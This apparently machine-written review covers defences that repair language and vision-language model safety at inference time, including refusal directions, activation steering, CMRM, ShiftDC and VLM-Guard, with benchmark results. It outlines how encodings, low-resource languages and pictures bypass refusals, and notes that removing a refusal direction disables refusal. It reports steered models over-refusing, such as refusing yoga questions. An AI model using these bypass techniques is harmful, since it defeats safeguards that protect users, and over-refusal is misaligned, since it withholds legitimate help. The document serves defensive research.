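# Repairing unsafe responses at inference time with internal states from inputs where safety training works

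## Why safety training fails on some inputs, and how hidden states can be edited

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them on very large collections of text, then train them further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This later stage, safety training, works best on inputs that resemble its examples, which are mainly English text chats. A model that declines a harmful request in English text may answer it when it is written in a language with little training text, accompanied by an image, spoken or encoded. One group of proposed repairs changes the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing the trained model itself, so that it processes such inputs more like English text.

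In an early example, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked Claude v1.3, then a leading Anthropic model, which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. It refused, but it answered when they sent the same question in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. The problem persisted in later models. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, show a prompt that draws a safe response in English and harmful ones in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English but 1% in Yoruba.

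Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. A large model apparently learns during pretraining to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably doesn't include such unnatural inputs. This explanation remains a hypothesis because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, but Wei and colleagues used it to design new attacks that worked. They also describe a second failure, "competing objectives", in which the wording of a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. A repair that transfers safety signals from English is less useful for this second failure, because it occurs on plain English inputs.

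Models that accept images or video have the same gap because their builders attach a vision component to a language model, and they inherit most of their safety behaviour from that language model. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, point out that unsafe images and videos are much harder to collect for training than unsafe text.

A *source input* is one on which safety behaviour works, usually English text chat, and a *target input* is one on which it fails. The *alignment gap* is the difference in how safely a model responds to the two when they contain the same request.

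### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A transformer, the design behind current language models, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and keeps what was there. With x for the vector of one token as it enters a layer, the layer computes

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

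Attn, the attention step, brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value for a given token at a given layer is a *hidden state*, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A Yoruba request and its English original pass through the same layers, so their hidden states are vectors in the same space, and researchers can subtract one from the other.

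Subtraction of averages already reveals a good deal. Take a set H of harmful prompts and a set N of harmless ones, write h(x) for the hidden state of prompt x at a chosen layer and token, and compute

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over H − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over N

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this *difference-in-means direction* for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction. They kept the one whose removal best switched refusal off and whose addition best switched it on, with the least change to other behaviour. When they removed that direction at all layers, the models answered harmful instructions they had previously refused. When they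 added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga and explained that yoga could be dangerous.

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful English requests, so a vector that separates the harmful prompts in that experiment from the harmless ones could represent harmfulness, the coming refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of these prompts were closer to those of other prompts with the same harmfulness, regardless of the model's response. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they were closer to those of prompts that received the same response.

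Zhao and colleagues then appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the *harmfulness direction* changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the *refusal direction* mostly left it at "No", even though the same vector makes a model refuse without the appended question. A target input can therefore fail because the signal for harm is missing, or because the signal is present but doesn't lead to a refusal.

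Refusal also has more than one dimension. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find several refusal directions that work independently. They also found cones of refusal directions, where a cone contains every mixture of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal read.

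Given that result, a roughly correct direction may be enough to repair a model, but switching to a different one will not necessarily reduce refusals of harmless requests. The choice still makes some difference, because on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, Wollschläger and colleagues got a better trade-off with their optimised direction than with difference-in-means.

### Operations on a hidden state

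Most proposals combine a few simple operations. Below, h is the hidden state for the input whose response is being repaired, h′ is the edited state, and r̂ is the direction r scaled to length 1.

**Adding a vector.** The basic form of *steering* adds a vector r to the hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αr, where the number α sets the strength. Every input gets the same addition, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) documents that the size of the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

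*Ablation* removes the component of a hidden state h along a unit direction r̂: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂. The dot product h · r̂ measures how far the state extends along r̂, and the subtraction brings that extent to zero. Researchers use ablation mainly to test what a direction does.

**Re-centring** replaces the hidden state h with h′ = h − m, where m is the average hidden state of neutral inputs of the same kind. If an attached picture shifts every hidden state by roughly the same amount, m contains that shift and the subtraction cancels it. D'Incà and colleagues estimate m from images filled with random colours, which have no meaning.

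**Patching** overwrites activations in one run of the model with activations stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For a hidden state h, this means h′ = h_source, where h_source is the stored state. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a standard example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a hidden state from the first run into the second moves the output from Rome towards Paris, that state carried the relevant information. One can also copy only the component along a unit vector r̂ and leave the rest of h unchanged: h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · r̂) r̂.

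Patching is more useful for diagnosing failures than for fixing them in a deployed system, because it needs the source version of the request at the moment of use. A system that already has a faithful English translation could simply check that translation instead. Negative results also need careful interpretation, because *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that, in idealised networks, patching one place at a time can miss interactions between places.

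**A learned linear map** changes the hidden state h to h′ = h + λΔh, where Δ is a matrix fitted to examples and λ sets the strength. The change therefore depends on the input. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) constructs Δ in two steps. It first finds the directions along which a large sample of harmless hidden states has almost no component, and restricts Δ to act only on components in those directions, so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts. It then fits Δ by regularised least squares so that Δh is close to the refusal direction for malicious prompts. This method cannot change a harmful state that lies entirely within the directions that harmless states also use.

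A **gate** steers only the hidden states that pass a test: h′ = h + g(h)αr, where g(h) is 1 if the state passes and 0 otherwise. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) compares the state with a second vector, the condition vector, and steers only when the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. Its results depend heavily on the layer and the threshold. D'Incà and colleagues use a one-sided version with no separate classifier. Their steering vector is max(0, (h − m) · r̂) r̂, which is zero when the re-centred state, h − m, points away from refusal. A second rule sets the vector's strength.

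None of these operations is specific to the alignment gap. Computing a refusal direction from English text and adding it to the hidden states of other English text is ordinary steering. So is the original use of the map from Sheng and colleagues, who fit it to malicious text prompts and use it against text jailbreaks. An intervention counts as *borrowing* when hidden states from source inputs, or directions computed from them, change how the model processes target inputs. For example, D'Incà and colleagues compute a refusal direction from text alone, with no unsafe images, and apply it to images and video. Methods that use a few labelled target examples to set a threshold still borrow the direction, though they save less data.

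Reading or overwriting hidden states requires access to the model's internals. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights, but a customer who can only exchange text with the model through a company's interface does not. An attacker with access can subtract a refusal direction as easily as a defender can add it.

### Shifted states and merged states

Whether borrowing can succeed depends on where the target hidden states lie relative to the source ones. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates instead of several thousand. Harmful text requests have the hidden state (4, 0), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) use the same kind of rule to model refusal in real networks: the model refuses when the projection r̂ · h exceeds a threshold.

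Suppose a target kind of input, such as a request with a picture attached, shifts both groups by (−3, 2). Harmful requests land at (1, 2) and harmless ones at (−3, 2). Both first coordinates are below 2, so the model answers both kinds of request. The two groups are still as far apart as they are in text, and adding the offset (3, −2) moves them back to their text positions.

| Inputs | Harmful | Harmless | The model refuses |
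|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | harmful only |
| Shifted target | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) | neither |
| Shifted target plus (3, −2) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | harmful only |
| Merged target | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | neither |
| Merged target plus (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | both |

The repair doesn't have to be exact, because any offset that adds more than 1 and at most 5 to the first coordinate gives the right refusals. The difference-in-means direction from text, r = (4, 0), works for any strength α above 0.25 and at most 1.25. Above 1.25, the model starts to refuse harmless target requests.

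Two complications appear even in this small model. Adding r at full strength to ordinary text would move harmless messages from (0, 0) to (4, 0), so the system must detect which kind of input it has received. A gate copied unchanged from text would also never open for harmful target requests, because its threshold is 2 and they score 1. The gate needs either re-centred states or a new threshold between −3 and 1.

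Suppose instead that the target form brings both groups to the same point, (0, 2). An offset v moves every state equally, and (h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂, so the distance between the groups stays zero. If v adds more than 2 to the first coordinate, the model refuses everything; otherwise it refuses nothing. A gate or a learned map at this layer can't separate the groups either, because a function gives identical outputs for identical inputs. A repair would have to find the missing information at another layer or token, in a patch from a source run, or in further training that teaches the model to tell the two groups apart.

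Real groups of hidden states are spread out, and they can shift and partly merge at the same time. One useful measurement is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. Shifting both groups by the same amount does not change the AUC. In the example, it is 1 for text and for the shifted target, and 0.5, or chance level, for the merged target. A high AUC does not show that the model uses the direction when it refuses, so researchers still have to add or remove the direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A low AUC rules out only the direction and layer tested.

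Researchers on multilingual safety disagree about whether harmful and harmless prompts merge in the model's hidden states or stay separate but shift. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports the merged explanation. It found that refusal directions run roughly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts often lie too close together outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) supports the shifted explanation, since it found that the two groups remain separable in low-resource languages while their scores drop. Ifebi and colleagues report both, depending on how the prompt is disguised. In several less-resourced languages, the signal for harm survives but stays below the threshold. For text that they transcribed from a non-Latin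 script into Latin letters, they conclude that the signal itself collapses.

### Measuring a repair

The most common yardstick is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. A defence can bring it to zero by refusing everything, so it means little without the rate of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues combine two refusal rates into *selectivity*:

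selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Suppose steering raises refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 60%. The attack success rate falls, but selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, also falls, from 45 points to 35. Selectivity alone doesn't show how often a model refuses. It is 50 points both for a model that refuses half of all harmful requests and no harmless ones, and for a model that refuses every harmful request and half of the harmless ones.

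Papers define success differently. Anyanwu and colleagues count a response as a success only if native speakers find harmful content in it. Ifebi and colleagues count any coherent response that their classifier does not label a refusal, so a harmless answer that misses the point of the request can count as a success.

A model can seem safe on target inputs because it does not understand them. Among the six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested, Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, 1%, but the annotators judged that it had understood only 8% of the prompts. A repair that improved its understanding of Yoruba might well make it more dangerous.

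Scoring thousands of responses by hand is expensive, but automated methods make errors of their own. Keyword matching looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used it and noted that it does not test whether a response is coherent or harmful, so they added a classifier for harmful content. This weakness matters more than usual for steering, which pushes a model towards those phrases. Keyword matching counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and it counts garbled text caused by steering too strongly as an answer. It also needs a list of phrases for each language tested.

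The usual alternative is to use a second language model as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several such judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to direct requests and to attacks, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample included only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that judges handle well and overstates how often they err across a whole test. But attack success rates count these flagged responses, and many of the rates came out too high. The same paper cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, which could distort evaluations of defences that make models apologise.

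Judge errors can distort comparisons between attack success rates as well as the rates themselves. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a steering defence for models that take speech, includes a blind human check of 500 judge labels. The check found that the judge had wrongly labelled 43 responses unsafe and 3 safe. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that it probably understates the defence's benefit. The first conclusion is reasonable because most of the errors were in the same direction, but the totals alone don't support the second. The benefit is the difference between the rates with and without the defence, so the effect of the errors depends on whether the 43 fell mostly on defended or undefended responses.

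Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals, checked 600 of the labels by hand, and agreed with 92.5% of them. The model wrongly labeled responses as refusals more often than it missed real refusals, so the reported refusal rates are probably somewhat high. Its errors may be larger in languages it handles poorly. Ifebi and colleagues translated responses back into English before scoring them, so their results depend on the translation. Anyanwu and colleagues used two native speakers per language, with a third person to settle disagreements.

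## Images: removing the shift a picture causes in the hidden state

In a vision-language model, an image encoder usually turns a picture into vectors, a small network converts these into the form of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. CMRM and ShiftDC, two early methods, try to restore the language model's own safety behaviour when a picture is present. Both compare the hidden state of a request that includes a picture with that of a text version, and remove all or part of the difference.

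The repairs in this section were tested on older open models, mostly from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The same pictures succeed less often against newer models. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates without any defence on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts harmful content into pictures. The rate was 37.62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15.13% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.73% for Qwen3-VL. On FigStep, whose pictures contain the harmful request as printed text, the rates were 42.80%, 35.20% and 12.60%. The results below help to explain how a picture can stop older models from refusing, but they don't show how much a current model would gain from the same repair.

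### The effect of a blank picture

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless pictures. A model can answer the questions without the pictures. The researchers kept the questions fixed and varied the pictures. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

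| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with original picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Question with blank picture | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Question with noisy picture | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Question with caption, no picture | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Question alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |

For the 7B model, the original pictures raise the unsafe rate by about 60 points over the question alone, and blank pictures raise it by 55, so most of the effect comes from the presence of a picture rather than its content. For the 13B model, blank pictures raise the unsafe rate more than the originals do.

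Other tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B found the same effect, but smaller. In *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a blank picture raised the attack success rate on 100 malicious questions from 15% to 34%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase of about 28 percentage points on HADES, another collection of harmful requests.

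Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to training the image encoder and the language model separately. As a result, inputs with pictures may produce hidden states outside the region in which the language model learned to refuse. In a two-dimensional plot of last-token states from the top layer, inputs with and without pictures formed separate clusters in all three models. The plot shows that a modality shift exists, but not that it causes the lost refusals, so they cancelled the shift and checked whether refusals came back.

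### CMRM: cancelling the shift of an empty picture

Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), starts from three hidden states for the same question at the same layer. The state h_t comes from the text alone, h_c from the text with a meaningless picture such as a blank one, and h_o from the text with its original picture. The method assumes that h_o consists of an ideal state h\*, which contains the picture's content without any modality shift, plus some share a of that shift:

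h_o = h\* + a(h_c − h_t)

Solving for the ideal state gives the correction:

h\* = h_o + a(h_t − h_c)

In the two-coordinate example from the background section, a harmful text request has the state (4, 0). Suppose a blank picture moves it to (1, 2), so h_t − h_c is (3, −2). Suppose also that the content of a real picture adds a further (0, 3), which puts h_o at (1, 5). With a = 1, the corrected state is (4, 3). The first coordinate is again above the refusal threshold of 2, and the (0, 3) from the picture's content remains.

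The correction only works if a picture's presence and its content have separate, additive effects on the hidden state. For a blank picture, h_o and h_c are the same state, so with a = 1 the formula returns h_t, which amounts to patching in the state from the text-only run. Tests with blank pictures are therefore weak evidence of whether the method can preserve what a real picture shows.

CMRM has two versions, and both change the last token's state at every layer. The sample-level version computes h_t − h_c for each request, which requires extra runs of the model on the text alone and on the text with a meaningless picture. The dataset-level version uses one fixed vector per layer. Liu, Shang and colleagues compute it by collecting h_t − h_c for a set of example requests and taking the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. This is not the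 same as the average difference. If a blank picture shifted every request identically, the average would capture the whole shift, but standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so no variation would remain.

The published equations also almost certainly contain a sign error. The paper defines the vector as v = h_t − h_c and its derivation adds it to h_o, but the equation for applying it is h_o − v. Both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference version have this error. In the example, subtracting the vector would move the blank-picture state from (1, 2) to (−2, 4), further from the text state at (4, 0). The experiments probably used the right sign, because the paper's plots show corrected states moving towards the text cluster. The dataset-level version could work with either sign in the formula, since a principal component can point either way along its line. A reimplementation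 of the sample-level version should add the vector.

The next table compares both versions on LLaVA-1.5-7B with fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures. "Mixed" training adds these examples to the model's original training data, and "post-hoc" training fine-tunes the finished model on them. ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, and LLaVA-Bench rates open-ended answers about pictures.

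| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe on VLSafe, original pictures (%) | ScienceQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.53 | 68.03 | 79.20 |
| CMRM, dataset-level | 5.41 | 65.89 | 78.70 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 3.15 | 66.14 | 77.30 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 2.03 | 69.28 | 87.80 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23 | 67.32 | 88.10 |

CMRM brought the unsafe rate close to its text-only level and lowered the ScienceQA score by about two points, though the 13B model's score stayed within half a point of the original. At least one form of fine-tuning did better than CMRM in every column of the table. On the original pictures, the 13B model gave unsafe responses 0.79% of the time with sample-level CMRM, compared with 1.13% after mixed VLGuard training and 0.56% after post-hoc training. CMRM's advantage over fine-tuning is that it needs no curated safety examples and no training. It increased response time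 by between 1% and 26%, depending on the model and the questions. A later section covers fine-tuning, including training that directly narrows the gap between text and picture states.

Some of the responses that count as safe are not refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked about using skis to hurt other people on a slope. With the dataset-level vector at a strength of a = 1, it gave advice on skiing responsibly. With the sample-level vector at the same strength, it answered, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean," and at 0.7 it clearly refused. With the dataset-level vector at a strength of 2, it produced "I am not sure about something".

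Confusion may thus account for part of the improvement. Results on a second set, 330 jailbreak prompts collected online, are consistent with this. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 12.73% of the text-only versions of these prompts. With blank pictures and the sample-level correction, the rate was 4.17%. A correction that only restored the text-only state should have produced a rate near 12.73%.

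The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of example requests. Correcting all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B left 4.32% of VLSafe responses unsafe, against 16.94% when correcting only layers 5 to 24. A vector computed from VLSafe alone reduced the unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts from 21.52% to 6.06%, so the shift is apparently similar for quite different questions. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, found this for harmless inputs too, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the shifts a blank picture caused on safety benchmarks and on general ones.

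Later tests of CMRM were less favourable, though they come from papers that propose rival methods. Wei, Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if at least two of three judges (a keyword rule and two safety classifiers) flagged it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CMRM lowered the attack success rate from 79.6% to 47.0% for MM-SafetyBench requests with typographic pictures, which show harmful keywords as text. For HADES requests with such pictures, the rate fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. CMRM also severely reduced ScienceQA accuracy, from 64.0% to 45.2%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, from 32.1 to 15.3.

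Han and colleagues found hardly any side effects in their own test, where the MM-Vet score fell from 41.91 to 41.11, but the benefit on HADES was also modest, a drop from 39.06% to 32.30%. They argue that the size of the shift varies between datasets and inputs, so any fixed strength a is too weak for some and too strong for others. A difference in strength could explain why one group saw heavy damage and the other almost none, although the set-ups also differed in other ways, since the two groups' undefended scores don't match.

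Han and colleagues propose a method with no strength to set. They collect the shifts that a blank picture causes across many requests, find the main directions among them, and remove the final-layer state's components along those directions. The method uses the comparison with text only to find the directions, and it sets the components to zero whatever values they had in the text-only run. This ablation lowered the HADES rate to 5.48% and raised MM-Vet to 43.98.

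### ShiftDC: changing only the safety coordinate

CMRM moves the hidden state along the whole shift caused by a blank picture, including any part unrelated to safety. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, try to isolate the safety-related part. Their method, Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC), corrects the hidden state only along the direction that separates safe from unsafe text.

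They work with inputs in which the harmful content is in the picture. For example, a user may ask how to make "this product" and attach a picture of a bomb. Deleting the picture would also remove the harmful content, so they replace it with a caption. The vision-language model writes this caption itself, after seeing the request and an instruction to describe the image.

Zou and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, to distinguish safe from unsafe inputs by their hidden states. The unsafe inputs came from 160 MM-SafetyBench instructions, each with three kinds of picture, and the safe ones came from LLaVA's instruction data. The probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers on captioned text, but only about 65% on the versions with pictures, where guessing would give 50%. When probes trained on text were applied to inputs with pictures, they classified about 95% of the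 safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. With pictures, the hidden states of the two groups partly merge, and both shift towards the safe side.

They then computed the safety direction s, the difference-in-means direction from unsafe to safe text, and compared it with the shift that pictures cause. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. Blank pictures also shifted the states of harmful requests towards the safe side. These results fit the idea that a picture makes a request look safer to the model, but the evidence is only correlational, because the groups were defined by whether the attack worked. D'Incà and colleagues, whose method the next section covers, report a different direction for the shift.

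#### What the correction borrows from the caption

Write x_img for the state of the request with its picture and x_cap for the state of the captioned version. The shift is m = x_img − x_cap, and ShiftDC subtracts the part of it that lies along s:

x′ = x_img − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s

Taking the dot product of both sides with s shows where the corrected state ends up. Since s · s = ‖s‖², the fraction cancels:

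x′ · s = x_img · s − m · s = x_img · s − (x_img · s − x_cap · s) = x_cap · s

The corrected state has the same coordinate along the safety direction s as the captioned text, and its components orthogonal to s keep their values from the image run. ShiftDC is therefore a form of patching that copies one component from the text run.

As an invented example, suppose the safe direction is (1, 0), the caption state is (−2, 1) and the image state is (1, 3). The shift from caption to image is (3, 2), and its part along the safe direction is (3, 0). Subtracting that part from the image state gives (−2, 3), which has the same first coordinate as the caption state, on the unsafe side, and keeps the second coordinate of the image state.

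Now suppose the caption leaves out the harmful detail and has the state (2, 1). The same formula gives (2, 3), which is further to the safe side than the uncorrected image state at (1, 3). The correction can't add a sign of harm that the caption omits, and it can even remove a weak one that the model had picked up from the picture itself. Captions probably work best for typographic pictures, where the model only has to copy out the words, and less well when the harm depends on a small visual detail.

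The equality holds at a single layer. The published code for ShiftDC measures the states for both versions in advance, and its example run then corrects layers 10 to 31. Correcting layer 10 changes the input to every later layer, so shifts measured in advance give an exact match only at the first corrected layer. Zou and colleagues got the worst results when they started correcting at layer 1 and the best when they started in the middle layers. They suggest that early layers don't yet represent safety as a clear direction. CMRM, which needs no safety direction, worked best when applied to all layers.

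ShiftDC can also separate states that have partly merged, because the extra run on the captioned text supplies the missing information. When Zou and colleagues asked the corrected models whether each request was harmful, the models' accuracy on inputs with pictures rose to about the same level as on text.

#### Results and scoring

A system with a caption could also discard the picture and answer from the caption. ECSO, an earlier defence, does this when the model judges its own first response unsafe. For their comparison, Zou and colleagues removed that check and replaced every picture with a caption. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

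| Defence | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench, typographic (%) | Attack success, FigStep (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 62.4 | 30.5 |
| Caption replaces every picture | 43.0 | 9.7 | 25.4 |
| ShiftDC | 39.7 | 8.5 | 30.4 |

Captions alone account for most of the gain in safety. ShiftDC's main advantage is that the model can still use the picture, which shows in the MM-Vet score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ECSO, which would normally leave most harmless pictures in place.

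On the same benchmark, the attack success rate for plain text questions was 49.2%, higher than the 39.7% that ShiftDC reached with pictures. These averages cover 13 scenarios with very different results. In the eight where the harm is plain, such as fraud and malware, the average rate was 22% for text, 53% for typographic pictures and 10% after ShiftDC. The other five concern political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where under the benchmark's rules the model should hold back an opinion or say that it is not qualified. The rates there were 92% for text, 96% for typographic pictures and 88% after ShiftDC. The language model seldom declines such questions in text, so ShiftDC has little safe behaviour to carry over to pictures.

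Generated images without words showed no alignment gap on average. Their rate without a defense was 45.4%, already below the text rate, and ShiftDC lowered it to 38.0%. The vulnerability in this test comes mainly from text printed in the images.

The scoring method makes all these rates uncertain. Zou and colleagues detected refusals by keyword matching, with a list of phrases that includes "However", "avoid", "responsible" and "In fact". A harmful answer with a warning can therefore count as safe. Wei, Li and colleagues found that a substantial share of harmful responses to such attacks contain safety warnings.

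Using a vote of three judges, Wei, Li and colleagues still found that ShiftDC helped, but unevenly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the attack success rate for typographic pictures from 79.6% to 42.2% on MM-SafetyBench, but only from 73.7% to 65.3% on HADES. The reductions were much larger on ShareGPT4V, from 65.1% to 13.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 55.1% to 22.2% on HADES. These requests state the harm in the text as well as in the picture, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones.

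Both groups found small losses in performance on most ordinary tasks. In the original tests, the largest fall on MM-Vet was 1.2 points, for Qwen-VL. In the later test, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 2.1 points on MM-Vet and nothing on ScienceQA, but its score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell by about a tenth. Zou and colleagues also checked for false alarms by asking the models whether harmless requests were harmful. The error rate rose by at most 1.6 points, but this test does not directly measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

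ShiftDC needs two extra passes through the model, one to write the caption and one to record the hidden states of the captioned text. On MM-SafetyBench, this increased the average time per response from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds. Replacing pictures with captions, as ECSO does, took 0.65 seconds.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to refuse it?

ShiftDC rests on the claim that pictures make harmful requests look safe to the model. Wei, Li and colleagues dispute this. They point out that the earlier experiments removed the harmful words from the text and used the picture to convey their meaning. A model may fail to infer an abstract harm such as fraud from a picture, and changing the wording may itself weaken refusals. They therefore kept the harmful text intact and added pictures.

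In this setting, linear probes on the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. In a two-dimensional plot, one axis separated harmless from harmful requests and the other separated refusals from harmful answers. The hidden states therefore appear to encode that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

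Both accounts may be right for their own inputs. When the text states the harm, the harmfulness signal remains but the model does not refuse, whereas the signal is weak from the start when only the picture contains the harm. This matches the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between harmfulness and refusal directions in text-only models. Moving a state along a harmfulness direction may therefore do little when that signal is already present.

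Wei, Li and colleagues use a direction d that runs from the average hidden state of refused requests to that of requests the model answered harmfully, computed from 50 examples of each, all with pictures. They measure how the hidden state shifts when the picture is added to the text of a request, and remove the part of the shift along d if the cosine similarity between the shift and d exceeds 0.2. By the algebra above, the resulting state has the same coordinate along d as the text-only state. Since d is computed from target inputs, this coordinate is the only part of the method that comes from the text-only input.

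On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction reduced the HADES rate for typographic pictures from 73.7% to 9.4% and left the ScienceQA score unchanged. Pushing the hidden state along d made the model answer 68% to 80% of the requests it had refused, which is good evidence that the direction affects refusal. The correction was weaker on HADES requests rewritten so that the text omitted the harm, where the rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. This may be partly because the text-only run then contains little harm to react to.

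### Two variants

SafeSteer combines a probe, which favours safer tokens as the model writes, with a vector meant to carry text safety over to pictures. Zeng and colleagues compute this vector from two averages. One, μ_pic, is the average state of harmful requests whose harm lies in a generated picture. The other, μ_text, is the average for harmful text with a blank picture. When a gate classifies an input as harmful, the method changes its state h to

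h′ = h + ‖h − μ_text‖ (μ_pic − μ_text)

As printed, the formula moves the hidden state away from the text average and towards the picture average, which is the opposite of the stated aim. It does not show which sign the experiments used.

The vector's effect depends on the model. Without the probe, it reduced the attack success rate for generated pictures from 23.04% to 4.14% on Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 38.65% to 38.31% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One reason could be that blank pictures already weaken LLaVA's refusals, which makes the source inputs, harmful text with a blank picture, a poor example of safe behaviour for that model. Even on Qwen2.5-VL, adding the vector to the probe lowered the rate only from 3.11% to 2.16%.

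Liu, Wang and colleagues derive VLM-Guard's directions from text alone. They use 64 harmful and 64 harmless "How to" questions and extract the main directions along which the paired hidden states differ. If a new input's state has a positive component along the first direction, the method enlarges the state's components along all of them. The paper also describes removing these components from the last token's state, which on its own would weaken the signal for harm.

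VLM-Guard lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 34% to 6% on questions with a blank picture, and from 72% to 6% on 100 requests that can only be understood from the text and picture together. But it also lowered the rate from 15% to 4% on text without a picture, and from 42% to 6% on text jailbreaks. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the method repairs the alignment gap that pictures cause or makes the model refuse harmful requests more in general. The paper's main comparison measures how fluent the responses are but not how often the model refuses harmless requests, so we also don't know whether the method increases those refusals.

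## Images and video: applying a refusal direction learned from text

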